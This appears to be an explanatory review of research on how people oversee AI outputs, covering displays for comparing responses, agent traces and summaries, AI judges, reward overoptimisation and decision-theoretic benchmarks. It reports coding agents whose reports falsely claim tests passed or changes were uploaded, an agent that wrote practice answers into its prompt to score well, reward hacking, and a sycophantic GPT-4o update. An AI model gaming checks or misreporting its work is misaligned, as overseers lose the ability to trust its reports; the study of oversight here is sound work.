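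Cabrera and colleagues tested these descriptions on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. They recruited 225 people and gave each one 30 items from a single task. Some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw both the answers and the descriptions. The researchers staged the answers so that the AI got one of 20 ordinary items wrong, three of five items of one difficult kind, and four of five items of another. The descriptions appeared only with the ten difficult items and gave either the AI's accuracy on that kind of item or the two labels it often confused.

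On the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images, people with descriptions did better than people working alone. They did not score significantly higher overall on any of the tasks than people who saw the AI's answers without descriptions. With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The description helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker that the AI usually mixed up. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, which suggests that they accepted its mistakes. People who also saw the description avoided this. They knew that the AI was probably wrong and could look at the picture to correct it.

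People working alone were already right on about 90% of the satellite images, so they had little need for a warning. On the reviews, people working alone were right only 56% of the time, and a warning that the AI was unreliable on very short reviews didn't help them tell which of those were fake. Any improvement on the reviews came mainly from the ordinary ones, where people relied more on the AI, perhaps because the absence of a warning reassured them.

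They could have used the warnings better by reversing the AI's answer on the difficult reviews. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time on some kind of review, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer on all ten difficult reviews and accepted the rest would have got 26 of 30 right, compared with 22 for someone who always followed it. A tool could make this easier by recommending an action as well as showing the AI's accuracy on that kind of review.

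The descriptions didn't change how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it, so a company that evaluated the descriptions with a satisfaction survey would have missed the improvement on the woodpeckers.

Developers also need enough tests of each kind of case to write an accurate description. If a test of 200 programs includes ten database scripts and four of them fail, the observed failure rate for scripts is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 17% to 69%. The description should include those counts, and the developer should repeat the test whenever the model changes, since an update that fixes the scripts could break the forms.

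## How well do reviewers judge long texts and agent runs from summaries, traces and samples?

A reviewer can look over a photograph or a rendering in a few seconds, but long texts take much longer. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who searched for business ideas among as many as 50 AI responses of about 350 words each. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 70 minutes, and any line could contain a serious mistake.

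Agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, produce even more to read. A reviewer can follow an agent's work through its trace, the record of its steps. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The typical session contained 59 actions. If one of those actions is wrong, a reviewer who opens ten at random has a 17% chance of opening it.

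Designers try to save reviewers time by highlighting parts of an output, drawing it as a diagram or summarising it. Each method steers reviewers away from some of the material, so they may miss a mistake there.

### Many answers to the same prompt

Gero and colleagues interviewed eight people who built or studied systems based on language models. All eight read outputs themselves, because automatic scores did not predict which model would work for their purpose. Many pasted the outputs into a spreadsheet, and one company founder printed a thousand and marked the ones that worked. To make reading outputs easier, the researchers built five displays that put all the responses on one page.

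| Display | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Plain grid | Full responses side by side, for example with one column for each model |
| Exact matches | The grid, with long passages that several responses share in the same colour |
| Unique words | The grid, with the five most distinctive words of each response highlighted |
| Similar sentences, in the grid | The grid, with one colour for sentences that use similar words at a similar point in different responses |
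| Similar sentences, interleaved | Those sentences listed under one another, with repeated words in grey |

They compared this set of displays with an ordinary scrolling list in an experiment with 24 graduate students. In one task, students picked the best of nine AI rewrites of an email and edited it. The displays didn't significantly change how long this took or how willing the students were to send the result. Students could read nine emails in a couple of minutes, which left little for the displays to improve.

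In the other task, students had up to ten minutes to list differences between 25 responses from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. They listed more differences with the new displays, and most found the task easier. They also worked longer, an average of 9.7 minutes compared with 8.8, which may explain part of the increase.

Gero and colleagues counted the differences but didn't check whether any were due to chance. A display that makes patterns easier to see does this for accidental patterns too. For example, if both models recommend flashcards in 20% of their answers about exam preparation, the counts in 25 answers from each will still differ by four or more about a fifth of the time.

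In one case study, a journalist developing a prompt for a web application had been reluctant to read many responses at once. When she looked at 50, she found one failure that would have broken the application. She was somewhat lucky, since a sample of 50 can easily miss a failure that rare.

The highlighting depends on similarities between the responses. A set of very different stories and poems had no highlights, while other sets had so many that the groups were hard to tell apart. The interleaved display also takes sentences out of context. This bothered a participant looking at legal arguments about trademarks, but not a researcher choosing the best version of each line in an outline.

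### A graph or a list

Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, went further by merging the responses into a single diagram, called GROVE. The program splits each response into words and links them in order. It then joins words from different responses if they have similar meanings and positions in the text. Each response remains a continuous line through the diagram, so the reader doesn't mistake a mixture of two responses for a real one. Words that appear in more responses are larger. For example, when the prompt asks for a short biography of an invented historical figure, a large "Elara" shows the reader at once that many responses use that name.

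Reif and colleagues compared the graph with a plain list in three experiments with people recruited online. In the first, people judged which of two sets of responses to the same prompt was more varied. The sets were generated at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. In the second, people answered questions about 20 responses, such as which name appeared most often. In the third, they compared 20 responses from each of two prompts, for example by deciding which prompt had probably produced a given sentence.

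| Task | People in the comparison | More accurate display | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which set is more varied | 36 | Graph | 12 percentage points |
| Answer questions about one set | 26 | List | 6 percentage points |
| Compare two sets in detail | 40 | List | 10 percentage points |

As with pie charts and tables, the better display depends on what the reviewer wants to know. The graph should work better for checking whether a model repeats itself, and the list for finding out what the responses say.

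The scoring behind the first result is questionable. Reif and colleagues counted the set with the higher temperature as more varied, but the temperatures differed by only 0.1. A small set from the higher setting could easily be less varied, so some answers scored as wrong may have been right. The second result leaves out 18 of the 44 participants, who didn't complete the task with both displays, so it may not hold for slower readers.

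Participants mostly liked the idea of combining the graph with the list, but the experiments didn't test the combination. In all three experiments, participants favoured the graph for understanding the range of responses, including the two in which they answered more accurately from the list.

The graph works best for short responses with a similar structure. With a set of long stories, it becomes too tangled to read. GROVE has a slider that simplifies the graph by fading words that appear in only a few responses. This helps reviewers see what a model usually does, but it would also fade a rare failure, so a reviewer looking for failures is better off not using the slider.

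### Rating fragments instead of whole answers

The displays described so far leave all the judging to the reviewer. An AI judge can score each response instead, but a single score doesn't show what was wrong. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EVALET*, replaced the single score with ratings of individual fragments. Their system works in five steps:

1. The user describes a criterion, such as whether a text suits young children.
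2. An AI model picks out the fragments of each response that matter for that criterion.
3. It labels what each fragment does, rates it as positive or negative, and gives a reason.
4. It calculates the response's score as the share of its fragments with a positive rating.
5. It groups fragments with similar labels from different responses and places them on a map.

In one example, an AI model describes immune cells to a child as "shooting their special microscopic guns". The system labels this phrase as personification when judging engagement, where it helps, and as war imagery when judging age-appropriateness, where it doesn't. Another response that compares the cells to armoured tanks appears nearby on the map, despite its different wording. If the group of such responses is large, the developer knows that the model relies too much on war imagery.

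Ten practitioners used this system and a version that gave only overall scores with written reasons. With the fragments, they found 48% more cases in which the AI judge was inconsistent or disagreed with them. They also felt more able to act on the problems they found in the responses. With overall scores alone, many gave up on the judge and read the responses themselves.

Part of the 48% may reflect how many ratings there were to check. For a given criterion, a reviewer can dispute eight ratings in a response with eight rated fragments, but only one in a response with a single overall score. Correcting fragment ratings is still useful because the system can apply the corrections to later responses.

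A list of fragments also doesn't show what an answer leaves out, such as a vital warning in a medical answer. Because every fragment counts equally, an answer with nine helpful fragments and one that gives a dangerous dose would score 90%. Reviewers could also anchor on the fragment ratings, as they can on any judge's score.

### Following an agent step by step

A reader can check a text by reading all of it, but an agent's final answer may be a single number, and the reason it is wrong may lie on a web page the agent visited 20 steps earlier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent browsed the web through Magentic-UI, an interface that shows the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of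 actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, people gave the agent several tasks and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

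Even a person who reads the trace can be misled by it. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes and read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the basket, but the basket on the restaurant's website contained only two.

People found the full trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary was a short text with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made. People then judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

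| Summary | Right verdict when the agent was wrong | Right verdict when the agent was correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so some of the differences between summaries may be due to the tasks. People's written explanations are more informative, and those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely, because "search for the price, then multiply" is a sensible plan even if the agent found the wrong price.

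### More confidence, but no more errors caught

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the specification. The display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

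People judged 77% of the answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the original trace, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the improvement came entirely from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected when using the original trace.

It did change how sure they felt. The table shows average confidence on a scale from 1 to 7.

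| What people did | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.5 | 4.2 |

With the original trace, people who accepted a wrong answer had doubts, which a manager could have used to decide which accepted answers to recheck. With the new display, people were as confident about the wrong answers they accepted as about the correct ones, so their confidence would no longer help the manager decide.

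Reviewers missed only 11 errors with each display, and the 95% confidence interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero. The evidence that the new display saved time is weaker. Reviewers who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with it and 271 with the original trace, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

The ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. The setting may also have hidden a benefit, because people could use a web browser and many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't do that in everyday life.

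### Understanding a trace and catching a mistake

Two other studies found that visual traces made people faster and more accurate. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a chain of icons. Each icon's shape shows the type of action, its size shows how long the action took, and red marks an action that failed. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested a display with separate views of the agent's activity, use of time, files and commands. Each study compared its display with the ordinary one for the same agent software.

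| | VibeTrace | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 8 |
| Correct answers with the ordinary display | 76% | 80% |
| Correct answers with the new display | 95% | 93% |
| Time per question with the ordinary display | 100 seconds | 145 seconds |
| Time per question with the new display | 44 seconds | 90 seconds |

Neither study asked people whether the agent's final result was right. Yan and colleagues used ten multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where an error had occurred or what had caused it. Participants who were asked where an error had occurred therefore knew that there was one. Zhao and colleagues asked people to find facts in the trace, such as how the agent had spent its time, and told them where to look.

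These skills help a developer repair a run that they know has failed, but they are less useful to a reviewer who has to notice the failure. A red icon marks an action that the software recorded as failed, such as a command that crashed. The agent that guessed the price of an aquarium ticket caused no crash, so no red icon would have appeared. Red icons can also mark harmless problems. In one run that Yan and colleagues describe, a web search failed because the agent had made too many requests, but later searches worked and the failure did not affect the result.

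In one run in the AgentGUI study, the agent's task was to improve a prompt for answering medical questions. It broke its instructions by writing the answers to its practice questions into the prompt, which then scored 100% on those questions and 42% on new ones. A reviewer should reject this run, so it would have made a good test of whether people notice a bad run. However, the study measured only how well people could find information about it.

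The accuracy gain is also less certain for AgentGUI than for VibeTrace. One of the eight participants scored only 50% with the ordinary display, and without that score the average for that display would have been about 84%. The time saving doesn't depend on that score, and people were faster with AgentGUI on all five types of question.

### What the output shows and what the steps show

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, tested both understanding and detection with the same 20 people. Their program, Trace2Flow, turns a finished run into a workflow diagram with a box for each operation and arrows for the data that passes between them. Users can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, and can rerun that step. In the comparison condition, people had the chat with the agent, a list of completed steps and the output files.

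People who saw a workflow diagram of the agent's steps answered 82% of questions about its process correctly, compared with 57% without the diagram. In 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram, they also judged correctly whether the task had succeeded, compared with 7 of 23 without it. So such a diagram can help people detect failures as well as understand them, but how much it helped depended on the error.

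| Error | Caught without the workflow | Caught with the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The prompt swapped the articles meant for a chat channel with those meant for a spreadsheet | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the list of old reviews but didn't use it to remove duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

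The missing sheet was fairly easy to catch from the output, because anyone who knew there should be three sheets could count them. In the workflow, it appeared as a missing branch. The swapped articles were much easier to see in the workflow, where the arrows led to the wrong places. People had to read the articles and remember which kind belonged where to find that mistake in the output.

The fictional place was a content error. The workflow showed that the agent had checked each candidate's location, as it should have. Reviewers could see that the result was wrong only by reading the CV and questioning the place name. One participant opened the folder, saw three CVs and three rows in the results, and concluded that the task had worked.

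The duplicate reviews were hard to spot either way. The workflow contained the step that read the old reviews, but no arrow led from it to the step that saved the new ones. Most people overlooked the missing arrow. They may have assumed that because the agent had read the old reviews, it had also used them.

Wu and colleagues also recorded what people looked at. People who checked only the output were right in one of ten sessions, and those who checked only the workflow were right in neither of their two. People did best when they compared sources, such as the output and the prompt. They were right in 11 of 13 of these sessions with the workflow and 6 of 10 without it. People chose how to check, so careful people may have compared more sources and also judged better for other reasons.

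Every run in this study contained an error, so a participant who rejected every run would have had a perfect score. The study therefore can't rule out that the workflow also made people more suspicious of good runs. But suspicion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 70% of the people who found the swapped articles or the missing sheet said the workflow had helped them notice the problem.

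Wu and colleagues' result looks much better than the one for Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' redesigned trace, probably in part because two of the four errors changed the shape of the workflow. The fictional place changed only the contents of a step, as a wrong price on a website would, and the workflow helped only one more person with that error. Wu and colleagues' comparison display was also weaker, since it didn't include the full trace.

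### The agent's own report

Many reviewers read the agent's report of what it did and never open the trace. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these reports with logs of the coding sessions, which the software records, not the agent. The typical report contained four claims, and the average report covered about 9% of the agent's actions.

A report that listed all 59 actions would be as long as the log, so most omissions are harmless. The researchers tested how much a reader could infer from the reports by giving them to an AI model and asking it to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading files or running commands. Its lists matched the logs with an average score of 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. No people took part in the test, and a developer who knows the project could probably infer more.

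The truth of the report's claims matters more to a reviewer. One report stated that all tests passed, but the agent had only searched through the test files and never run them. Another stated that the agent had uploaded its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no upload. Both reports described the result the user wanted. A reader can't spot these false claims from the report alone, because a true report would look the same.

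Reports also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. For example, an agent might plan to read a file, edit it and run the tests, then skip the tests but still report all three steps. The correlation was fairly strong (0.55), but it concerns the order and type of actions and doesn't show how often reports are false.

How much an agent's report leaves out is also a weak sign of whether developers will later change or remove its code. In sessions where they did, the share of actions missing from the report was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

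A review tool could put each claim next to the logged action that supports it, and flag claims that have no such action. "All tests pass" would then appear beside the test run, or beside a note that no tests had run. This is hard to automate. When the researchers had an AI model check 99 claims against the logs, it accepted 67% of them, while a person checking the same claims accepted only 36%. The researchers chose the claims to cover different kinds of verdict, so neither figure shows how often agents' claims are true in general, but the model was too lenient. It was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better. A company could find out by having a person check a sample of the claims that the model accepts.

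## When does looking at an output add to its score?

A reviewer who has a score for an output can also look at the output and form an impression of it. A reviewer who combines the impression with the score badly can do worse than one who relies on the score alone. A standard calculation with invented numbers shows how much looking can help or hurt.

### Combining a score with an impression

Suppose a generator makes web pages whose true quality follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. An automatic score for each page equals its quality plus a random error, and so does a reviewer's impression. The two errors are also bell-shaped, and they are independent of the quality and of each other. If an error has variance v, the correlation of that score or impression with quality is

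r = 1/√(1 + v).

Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, turned correlations into a figure that is easier to interpret: the chance that whichever of two random items is higher on one measure is also higher on the other. For two random pages, the chance that the better one has the higher score is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. A reviewer can also average the score and the impression. With a weight of w on the impression and 1 − w on the score, the average has an error variance of

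(1 − w)² × (score's error variance) + w² × (impression's error variance).

This is smallest when the weights are inversely proportional to the error variances. The table shows how often each method picks the better of two pages, assuming the impression has an error variance of 1.

| Basis for the choice | Good score (error variance 0.25) | Poor score (error variance 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 85% | 65% |
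| Impression alone | 75% | 75% |
| Best weighting | 87% | 77% |
| Equal weighting | 84% | 73% |

With the good score, the best weighting is 80% for the score and 20% for the reviewer's impression of the pages, and looking at the pages then adds only 1.4 percentage points. A reviewer who weights the score and the impression equally loses about as much by looking. The impression helps only if its weight stays below 40%. In the drone experiment, people chose worse when renderings were added to the data, perhaps because they gave their impressions too much weight.

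With the poor score, the best weighting gives the reviewer's impression four times the weight of the score, and looking at the output adds as much as 12 points. Equal weighting does much better than the score alone but slightly worse than the impression alone, so the risk here is that the reviewer trusts the score too much.

### Qualities that the score leaves out

A company can reduce random error in a score by running more tests, but more tests of the same kind won't measure anything those tests miss. Suppose half of the variance in the quality of web pages comes from whether their buttons work, which the tests measure perfectly, and the other half comes from how easy the pages are to use, which the tests don't measure. If the two are independent, the higher-scoring of two pages is the better one only 75% of the time, even though the score contains no random error.

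Adding the reviewer's overall impression to the score, with the best weighting, raises accuracy to 80%. A reviewer who judged only ease of use might make smaller errors. If the error variance on that narrower question were 0.25, the score and the reviewer's judgement together would be right 87% of the time.

In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR measured how much one widely used score leaves out. The score comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software, where an automatic grader tests whether an AI agent's code solves each problem. METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have rejected roughly half of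 the changes that passed, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

Some of the rejected changes had poor style, which the tests don't check. Others broke other code or didn't fix the problem, so the tests also missed the kind of faults they were meant to catch.

The maintainers' judgement was noisy too. When METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest rate anyone could expect, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would get an adjusted score of 50%. The AI models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their code after feedback, so the share of rejected changes could be lower now. But when two changes both pass every test, a pass-or-fail score can't help a reviewer choose between them, so the reviewer has to get any further information from the code.

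### Errors with a common cause

A second opinion is most useful when its errors are independent of the first's. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If both examine the patient and both flag it, the chance is 83%.

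Combining the doctor's and the AI system's judgments would help much less if the same shadow on an X-ray misled both. An attractive layout could mislead both a reviewer and an AI judge that scores screenshots. Suppose the two errors in the example with the good score have a correlation of 0.5. The reviewer's error is then equivalent to the score's error plus noise, so the best weight for the reviewer's impression is zero. Weighting the two equally lowers accuracy from 85% to 81%.

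Reviewers who don't realise that the errors are related may mistake agreement for independent confirmation, which is called correlation neglect. In the model Amin and colleagues use to study it, a person and an AI system each average several pieces of evidence, some of which they may share. Suppose a reviewer has four pieces of evidence about a page, an AI judge has two, and each piece equals the page's quality plus an error with variance 1. Suppose also that the reviewer weighs the judge's score as though both of the judge's pieces were new.

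| Evidence the reviewer uses | Average squared error of the reviewer's estimate |
|---|---|
| Own evidence only | 0.20 |
| Own evidence and the score, both of the judge's pieces new | 0.14 |
| Own evidence and the score, one piece new | 0.18 |
| Own evidence and the score, neither piece new | 0.22 |

In the last row, the reviewer counts the same evidence twice and would have done better without the score. A more capable judge may not remove the overlap. Amin and colleagues show that if an AI system gathers more evidence at random from the same pool, the share of its evidence that the person already has stays about the same.

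### Outputs selected for a high score

The calculation for web pages assumed two random pages, but developers often generate many outputs and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n). They may also train the generator to score well. Both methods favour good outputs, but also outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores. If average quality is zero and the errors are independent and bell-shaped, a page with score s has an expected quality of s/(1 + v). A page that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2.4 with the good score and only 0.6 with the poor one. High scores exaggerate quality, but pages with higher scores are still better on average.

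Real reward models can do worse than this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judgement, because human labels are expensive. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimised outputs to score well on the smaller ones. As they optimised harder, the outputs' reward from the large model first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the curve

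R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selected outputs differ from ordinary ones. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β).

Gao and colleagues point out that independent bell-shaped errors can't cause such a fall. They attribute it mainly to patterns that hold for ordinary outputs but not for extreme ones. For example, if longer answers are usually better, a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimisation will then produce answers that are longer than is helpful.

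*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example with only three possible outputs.

| Output | How often the generator produces it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score has a correlation of 0.88 with quality, almost the same as the good score for web pages (0.89), but the worst output, C, has the highest score. Average quality is 0.74 for a random output, 0.84 for the highest-scoring of four, 0.73 for the highest-scoring of 20, and 0.47 for the highest-scoring of 100. It falls in larger sets because they are more likely to include C, and a set of 100 has at least one copy 87% of the time.

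A company that tested this score on random outputs would rarely see C and would conclude that the score works well, but a reviewer who opened the winners of best-of-100 selection would see C most of the time. Looking at the outputs the score has selected is therefore more useful than its record on random outputs would suggest.

How much a developer can gain from optimising depends on the number of preference labels behind the score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a model with bell-shaped quality, the average gain cannot exceed

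σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence the developer allows, M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the share of possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Even if every output is relevant (p = 1), increasing the labels from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit only from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Once K exceeds the logarithm, allowing more optimisation doesn't raise the limit.

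Aouad and colleagues also trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people. The best gain grew roughly in line with √log M, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation across the settings they tested. For the smallest reward models, log M fitted about as well. The mathematical limit explains why gains level off, but not why quality fell in the earlier experiments.

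### Outputs trained to win approval

Developers also train models on human approval, which may inflate the reviewer's own impression of the outputs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that learn to look good under evaluation without doing what the developer wanted. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A reviewer would learn little from rewatching a video of the hand, but a touch sensor in the hand would expose the problem.

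In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. The update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automatic evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

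The users' approval was weak evidence because the model had been trained partly to win approval. The experts also relied on impressions, but they knew OpenAI's written guidelines for model behavior and could notice when the model departed from them. A single incident can't show how reliable such testers are, since OpenAI doesn't report how often they doubted updates that turned out to be fine. But the incident does suggest that looking at outputs adds more when reviewers check for something the training didn't reward.

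### Missing information and misused information

When reviewers choose badly, the display may lack the information they need, or they may misuse the information it gives them. In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) separate these causes by calculating how well a perfectly rational person would do. The baseline is that person's average score without the display, and the benchmark is their average score with it. The difference is the value of the information in the display.

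In their example, someone must decide whether to salt a car park on a night that might freeze. Leaving it unsalted loses 100 points if it freezes, and salting it needlessly loses 10. The forecast low is always 5°C, but the standard deviation can be 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, so the chance of freezing ranges from 0.6% to 15.9%. Without a forecast, the best policy is never to salt, which loses 7.96 points on average. Someone who sees the standard deviation should salt when it is 4 or 5, which reduces the average loss to 5.69 points. The information is worth the difference, 2.27 points. A display that shows only the forecast low is worth nothing because the low is the same every night, and training people to use it would not help.

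The same method works for the automatic checker in the earlier example, which flags half of the faulty programs and 5% of the sound ones. With 1,000 programs and an 8% failure rate, accepting everything loses 800 points. Rejecting the 86 flagged programs and accepting the rest loses 446, so using the warnings saves 354 points.

Suppose reviewers see these warnings and still lose 800 points. If they rate flagged programs as riskier but accept them anyway, they have understood the warnings but are making poor decisions with them. Wu and colleagues call this optimisation loss, and a reminder of the penalties might reduce it. If they give flagged and unflagged programs the same ratings, they aren't taking in the warnings. This is belief loss, and a clearer display might help. Researchers measure the two losses by calculating the best score anyone could get from the reviewers' ratings alone, then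 comparing it with the benchmark and with the reviewers' actual score.

Comparing a result with the baseline can also make it look less impressive. An earlier study of bus arrival times reported that with one display, about 80% of decisions earned more than 90% of the best possible score. Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who ignored the display and always left at the same time could earn between 90% and 96% of the best possible score.

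Amin and colleagues prove a related result. For squared error and some similar measures, the benefit of AI help equals the value of the new information minus a penalty for misusing it. The same is true in the web page example. With the good score, the reviewer's impression could add 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, but giving the impression and the score equal weight loses about 2.8, so the reviewer ends up about 1.4 points less accurate than the score alone.

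The value of new information depends on what people already know. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure it by comparing the best possible score from people's existing decisions with and without the new information. They tested the measure with 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with a prediction from one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One used only four facts that participants could understand, such as the year a house was built. The other also used two facts that the researchers had disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so its predictions could add more to people's own estimates.

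The model with more to add reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other model. The gap grew to 6.9 against 5.3 when the display highlighted the facts through which the model added most to people's own judgement. Both models would have looked equally useful on a leaderboard. The experiment was designed to make one of them complement people, so the gap could be smaller in ordinary use.

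Guo and colleagues also reanalysed data from people who judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI model's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and the decisions people made alone contained about 15%. When people could see the model's predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30%. Their main problem was that they did not use much of the information they were shown, so adding more data to the display would not have solved it.
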